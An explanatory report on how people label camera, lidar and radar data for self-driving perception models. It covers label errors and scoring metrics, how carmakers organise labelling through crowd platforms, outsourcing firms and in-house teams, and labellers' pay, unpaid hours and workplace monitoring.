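# Human data labelling for perception models: working conditions, speed and quality control

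## What do people label in camera, lidar and radar data?

Data labelling for perception models is the work of marking the objects in recordings from cameras, lidar and radar. A perception model is a trained program that turns this sensor data into a description of what surrounds a car, truck or robot, such as a van 30 metres ahead and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb to the left. Most perception models learn from labelled recordings, and training adjusts the model until its output is close to the labels. The people who label the data have several job names, including annotator, data worker and labeller.

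Developers use the finished labels, which they call "ground truth", to train and evaluate their models. But labels are only "estimations of ground truth", as Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) write in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*. The field widely assumes that label errors are far smaller than model errors, but researchers seldom check this.

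Public research datasets give the clearest view of labelling work. One of the most widely used is nuScenes, which the self-driving company nuTonomy (later Motional) recorded in Boston and Singapore and released in full in 2019. It holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset's sensors and labels in enough detail to show how a single scene is labelled.

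### What the sensors record

A camera records colour, edges and light. People can read its images without training and tell a police car from a taxi at a glance. But the image is flat, so it is hard to work out exactly how far away something is.

A lidar sends out infrared light and measures where it bounces back from. Each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of points in three-dimensional space. The lidar on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams, sweeps 20 times a second and returns up to 1.4 million points a second, accurate to about 2 cm. The points carry much less information than an image about what kind of object they belong to, and they thin out fast with distance. Caesar and colleagues counted as many as 12,000 lidar points on an object 3 metres away, and at most about 100 on one at 80 metres.

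Radar's radio waves have a wavelength of about 4 mm, which lets them pass through raindrops and snowflakes that block a lidar's light. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres, compared with 50 to 150 for a typical lidar. It measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, but only the part of the motion towards or away from the sensor, so a car crossing at a right angle shows almost no speed. Radar returns are sparser than lidar points. In nuScenes, an object has up to 40 radar returns at 10 metres and 10 at 50 metres. The nuScenes radars did not measure height. Newer "4D" radars do, giving distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and radial speed (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*).

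A labeller usually has several of these recordings open at once. AWS's *3D point cloud object tracking*, a set of instructions for people who label in Amazon's cloud tool, describes a typical screen. The point cloud fills the main window, and the labeller moves through it with mouse and keyboard. Camera images of the same moment can appear alongside it. Once the labeller has placed a box around some points, three smaller panels show the box from the top, side and back so that the labeller can adjust it precisely. Moving the box in the point cloud also moves it in the image, and vice versa. One shortcut shrinks the box tightly around its points, and another drops it onto the road.

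### One driving sequence, step by step

In nuScenes, people label two moments per second, called keyframes, which the team chose because the sensor data were well aligned. The cameras record 12 frames a second and the lidar 20. Each scene has 40 keyframes, and the whole dataset has about 40,000, with 1.4 million three-dimensional boxes, or about 35 per keyframe. Other datasets are labelled more often. *DrivIng* (2026), which describes a recent driving dataset, reports hand-made labels ten times a second.

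The basic label in a camera image is the bounding box, a rectangle around an object. *Perception*, the documentation for the robotaxi company Waymo's public dataset, specifies that the box fits tightly around the visible part of the object, with sides parallel to the edges of the image. If a van hides half of a car, the box surrounds only the visible half.

The matching label in the point cloud is the cuboid. It consists of seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for width, length and height, and one for the heading (yaw). Waymo fixes the two remaining angles at zero, so its cuboids never tilt. The lidar often hits only one or two sides of a vehicle, so the points do not determine its length. According to Justo Miro and colleagues, labellers then typically use a standard size. A lidar sweep also hits different objects at slightly different moments, so the boxes of fast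 vehicles can be metres out of place.

Some datasets project the cuboids into the image instead of having people draw separate image boxes. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) note in *nuScenes Revisited*, a later account of how nuScenes was created, that the resulting rectangles rarely fit tightly. Waymo had people label the camera and lidar data independently, then had human operators record which rectangle belongs to which cuboid.

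Before labelling can start, a written guideline has to settle many small questions. *Annotation Instructions*, from the Swedish labelling company Kognic, gives the example of a rule that a car's cuboid should leave out the side mirrors. The guideline must also define which objects to label. The nuScenes labellers marked an object if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. *4DLidarOpen* (2026), which covers objects out to 150 metres, describes labelling obstacles in the vehicle's own lane from as few as 5 lidar points. Waymo marks some areas, such as the far side of a highway, as zones where nobody labels anything. Because these rules differ between datasets, the same model output can be correct under one dataset's rules and wrong under another's.

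Each object then needs one ID for the whole sequence. In Amazon's tool, the first car is "Car:1", another is "Car:2", and the labeller uses the same IDs in every frame, according to AWS's *Understand the 3D point cloud object tracking task type*. Consistent IDs allow a model to learn tracking as well as frame-by-frame detection. They also save work, because once the labeller has placed a car's cuboid in two frames, the tool can estimate its position in the frames between them, which is called interpolation. If the car brakes hard between those two frames, the estimate may be wrong, so the labeller steps through the frames and corrects the cuboid where necessary.

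Annotators also label attributes, in addition to an object's class and position. nuScenes records visibility (how much of the object is hidden, or "occluded"), activity and pose. The *DrivIng* labels distinguish pedestrians who stand, walk or sit, and separate emergency vehicles from regular ones. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of labelling error from interviews with 20 experts in companies and research institutes. One of these types is missing attributes, including occlusion.

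Boxes leave out the road, the trees and the buildings. Segmentation covers these by giving every pixel or lidar point a class, but it takes considerably more labour. When the nuScenes team later segmented 1.1 billion lidar points, it saved work by first giving the points inside each existing cuboid that object's class, such as "car". People then labelled the background by hand and corrected wrong labels, such as those where a wheel meets the road. Where two cuboids overlapped, the team labelled the shared points as noise, which affected less than 0.8% of the points in every class.

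### Why radar labels usually come from another sensor

Little of this works on radar data alone. Radar returns so few points that a car has no recognisable outline. Radio waves also bounce off wet roads and windows before they return, which produces points where there is no object. Fong and colleagues report that these points often confused labellers who were not experts. *NVRadarNet* (Popov, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2022), which describes a radar model built at the chip maker NVIDIA, calls it "practically impossible" for people to pick out vehicles from radar points.

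*K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) describes in detail how one team worked around this problem. The dataset has 35,000 frames from a 4D radar, much of it recorded in fog, rain and snow in Korea. The radar's raw output is a four-dimensional block of signal strengths, which the team first turned into flat heat maps seen from above, the front and the side. Labellers still could not make out shapes, partly because the strong reflections came more from a car's metal wheels than from its body.

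The labellers worked in the lidar point cloud. They drew a rectangle around each object as seen from above, then set its height and vertical position to make a cuboid. Separately, the team found the offset in space and time between the lidar and radar by aligning recordings of nearby objects that show clearly in both. Software used that offset to convert every cuboid from lidar to radar coordinates. The paper gives the maximum alignment error as 0.5 cm, but this figure comes from the tool's resolution of 1 cm per pixel, not from measuring the error in the finished labels.

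The method failed in sleet and heavy snow, because ice or snow built up on the front of the lidar and the points for some vehicles ahead disappeared. For those vehicles, the labellers overlaid the radar heat map on the lidar view, checked the dashboard camera, and used a preset height for that type of vehicle. Fong and colleagues describe a similar combination of sources for objects beyond lidar range in nuScenes. Sideways position and size came from the camera, distance from the radar, and vehicle length from general knowledge of such vehicles.

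Radar labels can also come from camera images without a human labeller. Hu, Alsakabi and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels*, projected radar points onto images that a model had already segmented, and gave each point the class of the segment it landed on. *RadarScenes* (2021) describes a dataset in which experienced experts labelled the radar points directly, and calls the work "extremely tedious".

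Labels made from one sensor's data and reused for another omit objects that the first sensor missed. NVIDIA's lidar sits on the roof and its radars in the bumpers, so each can detect objects that the other misses. Popov and colleagues tried to reduce mismatches between the labels and the radar data by deleting vehicle labels within 70 metres that contained fewer than four radar detections. Some mismatches remained and appeared in the test results.

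### Training labels and test labels

Developers split a labelled dataset into three parts. They train the model on the largest part and use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They hold back the test set to measure how well the final model does on data that wasn't used to build it. The segmented version of nuScenes has 28,130 point clouds for training, 6,019 for validation and 6,008 for testing.

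Errors in training labels can change the model, especially when labellers make the same mistake every time. If they place every cuboid half a metre too far forward, the model learns to place cars too far forward by the same distance. A single stray mistake among many thousands of labels may have little effect.

An error in a test label makes the model's score wrong without changing the model, and adding more test data with the same flaw does not correct the score. At NVIDIA, labellers had not marked some vehicles that stood behind others, where the lidar could not reach them. The radar still picked up reflections from these vehicles, so the model correctly reported them, but the scoring counted them as false alarms. Camera-only models are similarly penalised on nuScenes, which includes objects that show up in lidar or radar but not in any image.

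The worst case is when the training and test labels contain the same error. A model that has learned the half-metre offset then scores well, and the problem can't be detected from the result. Justo Miro and colleagues found that position errors in existing test labels changed benchmark results by more than a new method typically gains over the previous one.

### How to score a box

Researchers mostly use intersection over union (IoU) to measure how well two boxes agree, whether the boxes come from a model and a labeller or from two labellers. IoU is the area or volume the boxes share, divided by the total area or volume they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

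Take a car's cuboid of length L, and a second one of the same size shifted by a distance d along the car's length. Width and height are the same for both and cancel out. The shared part has length L − d. Together the two boxes cover L + d. So

IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

For a car 4.5 m long and a shift of 0.5 m along its length, the score is (4.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 + 0.5) = 0.80. The same formula holds for a sideways shift, with the width in place of the length, but the score falls much faster. A sideways shift of 0.3 m on a car 1.8 m wide gives 1.5 / 2.1, or 0.71. The score falls most for small objects, and a lengthwise shift of 0.5 m on a pedestrian whose cuboid is 0.6 m long gives 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.09.

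| Shift along the length | IoU, car (4.5 m) | IoU, pedestrian (0.6 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 m | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 m | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 m | 0.64 | 0 |

IoU also mixes errors of position, size and heading into one number, so a score of 0.7 does not tell anyone what went wrong.

Average precision (AP) builds on it to grade a whole detector. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the minimum score for keeping a box. A high cut-off keeps few boxes, most of them right, and lowering it finds more of the labelled objects but lets in more false detections. AP summarises performance across all cut-offs as the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of detections that match a label) against recall (the share of labelled objects that the detector finds). It runs from 0 to 1.

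AP then depends on what counts as a match. KITTI, an influential driving dataset from 2012, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. For K-Radar, Paek and colleagues accept anything over 0.3. By the formula above, a 4.5 m car box can be off by about 0.8 m lengthwise and still count under the KITTI rule, and by about 2.4 m under the K-Radar rule, so AP figures from the two are not comparable. Caesar and colleagues matched boxes by the distance between their centres instead of IoU. In their comparison, that change put a camera-based detector ahead of two lidar-based ones on bicycles.

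The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of visible objects that have no label. If 100 pedestrians are visible in a recording and labellers have marked 95, the miss rate is 5%. AP does not measure this, because recall is calculated only over labelled objects. If a detector finds one of the other five pedestrians, the detection counts as a false positive and lowers the detector's precision. To measure the miss rate, somebody has to check the recording again for unlabelled objects. The nuScenes team found several missing labels this way, after rendering each scene as a video with the boxes drawn in.

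## How are large labelling operations organised?

A carmaker that wants millions of labelled objects needs far more people than its perception team has. It can post the work on a general crowd platform, pay a specialist platform to manage a crowd, contract an outsourcing firm with its own offices, or hire labellers itself. Some companies combine two of these. The choice determines who trains and checks the labellers, and who bears the cost when there is nothing to label.

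Labelling companies seldom name their customers in the car industry. In *Crowdsourced production of AI Training Data*, Schmidt (2019) could not find out which carmakers used which platforms, because the suppliers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. But many of the images that people were labelling in 2018 clearly came from streets near the headquarters of carmakers in southern Germany. Schmidt interviewed six heads of platforms and five labellers, logged in as a crowdworker, and used web-traffic data to see where the platforms' workers lived. The five labellers are a weak sample, since they all worked for one platform, which had recommended most of them for being especially successful. The study has more evidence on how the companies organised the work, but much of it came from company heads, who had services to sell.

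### Crowds, outsourcing firms and in-house teams

A crowd platform is a website that gives small paid tasks to remote freelancers. The oldest, Amazon Mechanical Turk, dates from 2005 and accepts tasks of almost any kind. Amazon runs the marketplace, while the customer selects, trains and pays the workers, writes the instructions, develops the drawing tool and checks the results. This suits customers who already know how to run a labelling project and want to keep the price down. Some developers of automated vehicles still used Mechanical Turk in 2018, but Schmidt found that general platforms could not deliver the accuracy that most carmakers wanted.

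Specialist platforms sell finished labels instead of access to workers. The main examples in 2018 were Mighty AI, Hive, Playment and Scale. Each built its own tools, trained and paid its own crowd, and checked the results before delivery, so the customer never dealt with a labeller. These platforms cost considerably more than Mechanical Turk, but customers could place very large orders at short notice. Hive's crowd was growing by up to 3,000 sign-ups a day in the first half of 2018.

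An outsourcing firm, often called a BPO (for "business process outsourcing"), employs or contracts labellers at its own sites, typically in developing countries. It cannot grow as fast as a platform, because each labeller needs a desk, but it has more control over its labellers and can train people who speak only a regional language or lack the equipment to work from home. CloudFactory had sites in Kenya and Nepal in 2018, and Samasource in Kenya and India. FlowingData (2018) quotes a BBC report about Brenda, who worked for a company in Kenya that supplied training data for self-driving cars. Brenda traced around the people, cars, road signs and lane markings in each street image, then around the sky, and recorded whether it was cloudy or bright.

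Tesla is the best-known company with a large in-house team. It first used an outside supplier, but the labels took too long to arrive and their quality was low, according to a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, summarised by CleanTechnica (2021). In-house labellers can take an odd case straight to the engineers, and the recordings never leave the company. But the company also has to pay its labellers between projects. Schmidt thought in-house teams would make no sense for most carmakers, because they need many labels at some times and few at others.

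### From carmaker to labeller and back

Two Waymo job advertisements describe how a labelling order begins. One is for a policy specialist in Mountain View, California, who works between the engineers and the labellers. An engineer asks for data to improve a model, often in vague terms, and the specialist turns the request into a written guideline, which Waymo calls a policy. Before Waymo starts driving in a new country, the specialist also consults people who know the local traffic rules.

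The specialist then runs a pilot, labelling a few tens of examples by hand to make a "golden dataset" that sets the standard of quality for the full operation. Labelling these examples also helps the specialist find gaps in the policy and revise it in quick rounds. Then the work goes into a queue, a stream of similar tasks for one group of labellers. One specialist looks after about ten active queues.

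Waymo's *Program Manager*, the other advertisement, is for a post in Hyderabad, India. The manager plans capacity by the month, quarter and year so that labellers are available when the engineers need them. The manager is also responsible for the quality of the finished datasets and manages the outside suppliers that run the large-scale work. Waymo therefore combines two of the four forms. Its own staff write the rules and judge the results, and other companies provide labellers.

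Labellers need training before they can start. On the specialist platforms that Schmidt studied, each type of task had its own training path, and labellers had to "level up" to reach harder, better-paid tasks. The platforms constantly measured each labeller's accuracy and reported it to them. Daryn Nakhuda, the head of Mighty AI, told Schmidt that the company sent new types of task to selected "sub-crowds", because people learn faster when a small group does many similar tasks than when the whole crowd does a few each.

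Labellers did not know how the platforms made these choices. Some logged in and found no tasks while colleagues had plenty, and they couldn't tell whether their accuracy was too low, they had too few points, or the company had picked another group. "Why don't I see any tasks?" was the most common concern in the platforms' forums. Moving to a competitor was also hard, because labellers lost their levels and had to learn a new tool.

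Once the labellers have qualified, the supplier splits the order into small tasks and later puts the results back together. This is harder for driving sequences than for single images. If two people each label half of a sequence, someone has to match up the object IDs where the halves meet. Small tasks also remove context, so a labeller who starts in the middle of a sequence will not have seen a cyclist who disappeared behind a van two seconds earlier.

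People and software take turns during production. By 2018, several platforms had a model segment an image first and then direct the labeller to the areas where its predictions were uncertain. Reviewers and automatic checks followed, in an order that varied by company. The German company understand.ai put most of its money into software so that it would need fewer labellers, while Playment concentrated on finding new, cheaper labellers and keeping them interested with game-like features.

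A labeller who finds something the policy does not cover asks a supervisor, and the supplier passes the difficult cases on to the customer's specialist, who may have to amend the policy. Earlier and later labels then follow different rules, and someone has to decide whether to redo the older ones.

The supplier delivers labels in batches, and the customer checks them and returns any that fall short. This is simple with one supplier, but some specialist platforms passed part of their work on to outsourcing firms. *Micro-work, Artificial Intelligence and the Automotive Industry* (Tubaro and Casilli, 2019) describes such small, low-paid tasks as part of long supply chains. In a chain of three companies, a labeller's question has to pass through two others before it reaches an engineer, and details can get lost on the way.

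### How carmakers changed the crowd platforms

In late 2017, a group of German crowd platforms noticed that demand had suddenly shifted to training data for automated vehicles. By 2018, 55 companies had permits to test such vehicles in California, and all of them needed millions of labelled images. Much of the work was redundant because different customers wanted very similar images. The customers could have saved money by pooling them, but Schmidt found that competition prevented this.

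The specialist platforms grew out of this demand. Five of them, including understand.ai, raised $55 million in venture capital within four years. They guaranteed at least 99% accuracy. Schmidt considers this probably the most consequential change of the period, because platforms such as Mechanical Turk had taken no responsibility for results. But the number means little without a definition of accuracy, because a dataset can meet one definition and fail another. An accuracy of 99% could mean that 99% of the boxes have the right class, that labellers found 99% of the visible objects, or that 99% of the pixels are correct.

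To keep such a promise, the platforms had to direct their labellers much more closely, which created a legal risk. A company that trains people, assigns tasks to individuals and keeps them away from the customer will struggle to argue that they are independent contractors, especially if they work full time. Workers had already brought a class action on this point in 2012 against another platform, CrowdFlower, which settled the case in 2015.

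The platforms also began to use different names for customers and workers. Customers bought from Scale or Mighty AI, whose websites were about artificial intelligence, while labellers signed up at Remotasks or Spare5, which promised easy money for small tasks. According to Schmidt, the platforms did this because the word "crowd" had come to suggest cheap labour and poor results. Some companies still use separate names. *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*, the home page of the large Australian supplier Appen, directs job seekers to a site called CrowdGen.

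Few customers visited the separate sites for workers, so traffic to those sites gave researchers a fairly clear picture of where the labellers lived. In 2018 about three quarters of the Spare5 workforce was in Venezuela. Hyperinflation there had pushed educated people with good internet connections into online work just as carmakers' orders were growing.

| Company | Name for workers | Claimed workforce, mid-2018 | Where the workers were, 2018 |
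|---|---|---|---|
| Mighty AI | Spare5 | 500,000 | Venezuela (about 75%) |
| Hive | Hive Work | 300,000 | Venezuela (55%, rising to 75%) |
| Playment | Playment | 300,000 | India |
| Scale | Remotasks | no figure | Philippines (31%), India (31%), others |
| Samasource | none, own sites | 7,000 | Kenya, India |
| CloudFactory | none, own sites | 3,000 | Kenya, Nepal |

The platforms reported these numbers themselves and appear to have included everyone who had signed up, whether or not they were still working. Schmidt considered web traffic a better guide to a platform's real size. Adding up the rows would also count many people twice, because labellers moved back and forth between Spare5 and Hive Work looking for tasks. Schmidt estimated that the car industry as a whole had "at least several hundred thousand" crowdworkers.

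The platforms had more labellers than work, and little reason to change this. Carmakers' orders arrived in waves, which even a platform with many customers often could not smooth out. Platforms instead kept far more people registered than they needed on an average day, so they could still finish a large order very quickly. The spare labellers cost them almost nothing, because labellers were paid only while they worked. Schmidt calls the oversupply "not a bug but a feature" for the platforms. The labellers bore the fluctuations in work, and those in Venezuela were often supporting a family on their earnings.

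### Who labels for carmakers now

Scale, now called Scale AI, has changed the most since Schmidt's study. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake for about $14 billion and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). A month later Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors (OODA Loop, *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*). The cuts were in the data-labelling business, and the company planned to hire more people to sell to companies and governments.

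Scale's main customers for data are now AI laboratories and technology companies. In its review of 2025, Scale AI (2026) describes the data business as growing and profitable, and reports ten new robotics customers and more than 150,000 hours of data for robots and other physical systems. The review names no carmakers. Some of the robotics work involves producing recordings rather than labelling them. Drew reports in *Inside Scale AI's New Robot Labs* that Scale hired hundreds of contractors around the world to operate robot arms. The company also builds AI applications for businesses and governments, and expects this side to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

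Carmakers can still buy labels from Scale AI. Scale AI's *The Automotive Data Engine* advertises 2D and 3D labelling of data from several sensors, though this doesn't show how many customers remain. Kognic, a competitor, argues in *Top 5 Scale AI Alternatives for Autonomous Driving Annotation (2026)* that Scale now prioritises language models and defence contracts. Kognic has an obvious interest in this claim, but Scale's own review of the year supports a good part of it.

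The labelling company iMerit has also changed owners. EXL (2026), a data and outsourcing company based in New York, agreed in June 2026 to buy it for up to $310 million, with $170 million due upfront. EXL completed the purchase on 3 August, according to a second announcement (EXL, 2026), which puts its total staff at about 68,000. That figure covers all of EXL's business and does not measure how many people label data. The June announcement is mostly about language models and mentions lidar, robots and automated vehicles only briefly, but iMerit still sells labelling for cameras and other sensors on mobile robots (iMerit, *AMR Training Data and Annotation for Robot Perception*).

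Appen, which bought CrowdFlower's successor Figure Eight, has gone in a similar direction. It advertises "human data for frontier AI" on its home page, and lidar labelling is part of one of its seven product lines. A carmaker looking for a supplier in 2026 can therefore choose between specialists such as Kognic and large companies for which driving data is a sideline.

Tesla has kept its labelling in-house, but the team's size and location have changed repeatedly. In 2022 its labellers worked in San Mateo, California, and Buffalo, New York. That June, Fortune (2022) reported layoffs in the Autopilot team, while the labelling teams in Buffalo were still growing. In a letter that InsideEVs quotes, Tesla told New York that it had added more than 250 jobs in Buffalo to help train its driving software.

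A Reuters investigation of May 2026, based partly on interviews with nine former labellers, gives more recent information. Hundreds of people in a Utah office watch clips from cars using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, mark good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers, according to the version in Carrier Management (2026). Tesla also has surges in demand, and it met one of them by hiring. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* recounts that the Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, and that most of their work in that period was on making the launch go smoothly. A separate team in Palo Alto reviewed near misses with pedestrians.

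The work includes drawing boxes, but much of it consists of judging what the car did. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) distinguish between work that prepares an AI system and work that verifies its output, and the Utah reviews are largely verification. The platform heads Schmidt interviewed had expected verification to become the more important market. They also pointed out that the data is highly confidential because it shows where a company's system fails. That gives carmakers a reason to keep at least this part in-house.

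Nearly all of these arrangements involve India. Waymo manages labelling from Hyderabad. Understand.ai combined part-time students in Germany with an outsourcing firm in India, and Playment, based in Bangalore, recruited only Indian workers. Bradbury, in an article for the computer maker Dell, reported that Playment had 250,000 contributors and got 70% of its business from automated driving. Much less of this evidence applies to China. Baidu and other Chinese companies were already developing automated vehicles in 2018, but none of the 13 suppliers in Schmidt's table came from China, so Schmidt's findings on platforms may not hold there.

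## What are labellers paid, and under what conditions do they work?

Schmidt estimated that an experienced crowdworker labelling training data earned one to two US dollars an hour in 2018, based on interviews with platform heads and labellers and on discussions in workers' forums. The platforms paid by the task, so beginners earned much less. People can label most street images from anywhere, and the work went to those who would accept the lowest rates. Crowd Guru, a German platform that had committed to fair pay, was competing with platforms whose Venezuelan workers cost a tenth as much.

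The three Venezuelans whom Schmidt interviewed made $1.50 to $2 an hour and $20 to $50 a week. That is roughly 10 to 33 hours of paid work, so their weekly earnings depended mainly on how many tasks they could get. Two women in Italy and Brazil, who had been on the same platform for longer, said their earnings had fallen sharply since large numbers of Venezuelans joined. One went from earning $100 a week to $50. The rate for some tasks dropped from 5 cents to 2, and fewer tasks were available.

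### What a $6.40 image could pay

Scale published its prices in 2018, so these wages can be compared with what customers paid. Nine annotations in one image cost a dollar if the customer ordered 10,000 images. Fully segmenting an image cost $6.40, or $16 for express delivery. According to Schmidt, this could take a person up to two hours without help from software.

Dividing the price by the time gives the most that a labeller could have earned:

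$6.40 / 2 hours = $3.20 an hour

The actual wage had to be lower, because the same $6.40 also paid for reviewers, software, office staff and any profit. Two hours of labelling cost $3.00 at $1.50 an hour, or 47% of the price. The same two hours would have cost $14.50 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, more than twice what the customer paid. Two hours is the upper end, though, and simpler images would have taken less time.

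If a model segments the image first and the labeller only corrects it, the same price covers far fewer hours of work. The times below are examples, not measurements.

| Time per image | Most the price could pay per hour | Cost of labelling at $1.50 an hour | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $3.20 | $3.00 | 47% |
| 1 hour | $6.40 | $1.50 | 23% |
| 30 minutes | $12.80 | $0.75 | 12% |

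A labeller gains from a faster tool only if the piece rate stays the same. Suppose a platform pays $3 per image and a new tool cuts the time per image from two hours to 30 minutes. The labeller's earnings rise from $1.50 to $6 an hour. If the platform then lowers the rate to 75 cents per image, the labeller earns $1.50 an hour again, and the platform or its customers keep the difference.

Mushro (2025), who is affiliated with the annotation company Sapien, writes in *From Double to Triple Burden* that some annotation firms base their pay per task on typical hourly earnings. Schmidt (2018) found that the specialist platforms had better tools than the older ones and paid more reliably, but did not necessarily pay more.

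### Pay in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Sama, an outsourcing firm formerly called Samasource. It employs more than 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, who label images and other data for customers that include developers of automated vehicles. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3%, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238), according to Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that rates employers. The new salary is about $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week.

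Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays more than the legal minimum wage in both countries, and pays on time. But the salaries are below independent estimates of a living wage, which is what a worker and their dependants need for a decent basic life. Sama says it bases its salaries on the Anker method, a standard way of calculating a living wage, but it left dependants out of the food costs. Food is usually a poor household's largest expense. Workers described living "hand to mouth", and some relied on loans.

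*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025, through a messaging channel set up by a local data workers' collective. Of the respondents, 120 label data, but half of all respondents also moderate content, and the survey did not ask who labels images. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. The lowest salary on Sama's pay scale falls in the same range, which makes the pay that workers reported more believable.

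The one precise figure for India comes from a project that relabelled street scenes and everyday photographs. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*) paid an Indian crowd provider €4.50 per annotator per hour for 5,000 hours, or €22,500 in total. They call this a competitive local wage after comparing purchasing power, but do not say whether the provider kept a share. If labellers received all of it and worked full-time, they would earn about €780 a month, several times what Sama's lowest-paid staff get.

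Freelancers' pay is harder to determine because they earn by the task and rates can change quickly. The news agency AFP interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Her hourly wage can't be calculated from those rates without knowing how long each task takes.

Ephantus Kanyugi, a labeller in Nairobi, told Arets in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that he earned $10 to $20 an hour when he joined Scale's site Remotasks in 2020. He said his pay fell as more people signed up, until he was working three hours for $2. This is one person's recollection, but it matches what the women in Italy and Brazil told Schmidt about Spare5.

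| Place | Employer | Pay | Local comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 2018 | Crowd platform | $1.50–2 an hour | Neighbours saw them as fairly well off | Schmidt |
| Kenya, 2025 | Sama, lowest salary | $238 a month | Above the minimum wage, below living-wage estimates | Fairwork |
| Uganda, 2025 | Sama, lowest salary | $247–266 a month | Above the minimum wage, below living-wage estimates | Fairwork |
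| Kenya, 2025 | Various | $200–300 a month (most common range) | Average of $540 a month | Wilson and colleagues |
| India, published 2026 | Crowd provider | €4.50 an hour | "Competitive", according to the customer | Penquitt and colleagues |

These figures come from different countries and types of employer, so they do not show how pay has changed over time. Still, Sama's lowest salary in 2025 was about the same per hour as experienced freelancers earned in 2018, unadjusted for inflation. Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) also cites rates of $1.50 and $2 an hour in the developing world. It takes these rates from earlier publications, and it covers content moderators as well as labellers.

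### Hours without pay

An hourly rate leaves out unpaid time. Mushro describes María, a mother of two in Caracas who typically logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. If she is 15 minutes late, other people may have taken all the tasks. Platforms advertise the work as flexible, but María has to keep checking the screen between caring for her child and her mother.

Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025, recruited through Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics, and groups on WhatsApp and Signal. Half said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently, and 71% had two or more jobs. The sample is very small and covers annotators of all kinds of data.

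Better figures on waiting time exist only for the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. Two thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time without tasks. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Eight additional unpaid hours would reduce the real rate to about $11.80. The survey covers data workers in general, including people who rate search results, so it is only a rough guide to the experience of image labellers.

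Office workers have unpaid hours too. For its 2025 rating, Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers, whom it found through unions, other worker organisations and a call on social media. Some said that correcting rejected labels, attending meetings and finishing their daily targets could fall outside their paid hours. Sama changed its overtime policy in response, so that all compulsory activities count as working time. Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum pay point in its rating, but some workers also said that managers had pressed them to work unpaid overtime by threatening to dismiss them.

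Freelancers can go unpaid for work they have finished. Kanyugi said that Remotasks could reject a whole task, and pay nothing for it, because he had labelled one image badly or taken too long. Even careful labellers would lose pay if one bad image were enough to reject a task. Someone who labels 98% of images correctly would make at least one error in about 18% of ten-image tasks, and would go unpaid for all of those tasks, assuming that errors are independent and reviewers catch every one.

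According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, Scale uses trained specialists to review pay disputes and lets contractors report concerns anonymously. The paper's statement on the treatment of contractors also says that Scale sets pay by project, skill and regional living costs, and shows the rate on its platform. It says that Scale uses the Anker method, as Sama does, but it gives no pay rates, and Sama's example shows that a company can refer to the method and still pay less than a family needs.

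### Targets, monitoring and health

Labelling software records how much work each person does and how often reviewers correct it, which makes close supervision easy. At Remotasks, Kanyugi had to leave his webcam on, and tracking software monitored what he did on his computer. He does not know whether the company kept the recordings. Sama stopped using screen-monitoring software in 2023, after Fairwork's first review, but workers told Fairwork during the second review that supervisors constantly walked the floor. One said managers even controlled visits to the toilet.

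Sama now sets daily targets automatically from each team's average performance. The company introduced this so that workers could reach their targets within normal hours. It could also make that harder, because a team that speeds up to meet its target raises its own average, and perhaps its next target. Workers who miss targets can get formal warnings, and a bad record makes Sama less likely to renew their contracts.

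The Aapti Institute, drawing on expert interviews, meetings with labour groups and earlier research, describes harsher systems elsewhere. Employers often require 98% to 99% accuracy, and workers who fall short may lose their jobs or have to work extra hours. In the Philippines, some companies penalise a whole team when one member misses a target, for example by cancelling days off. The institute doesn't separate labellers from content moderators in most of these findings, so it is unclear how common such penalties are in image labelling.

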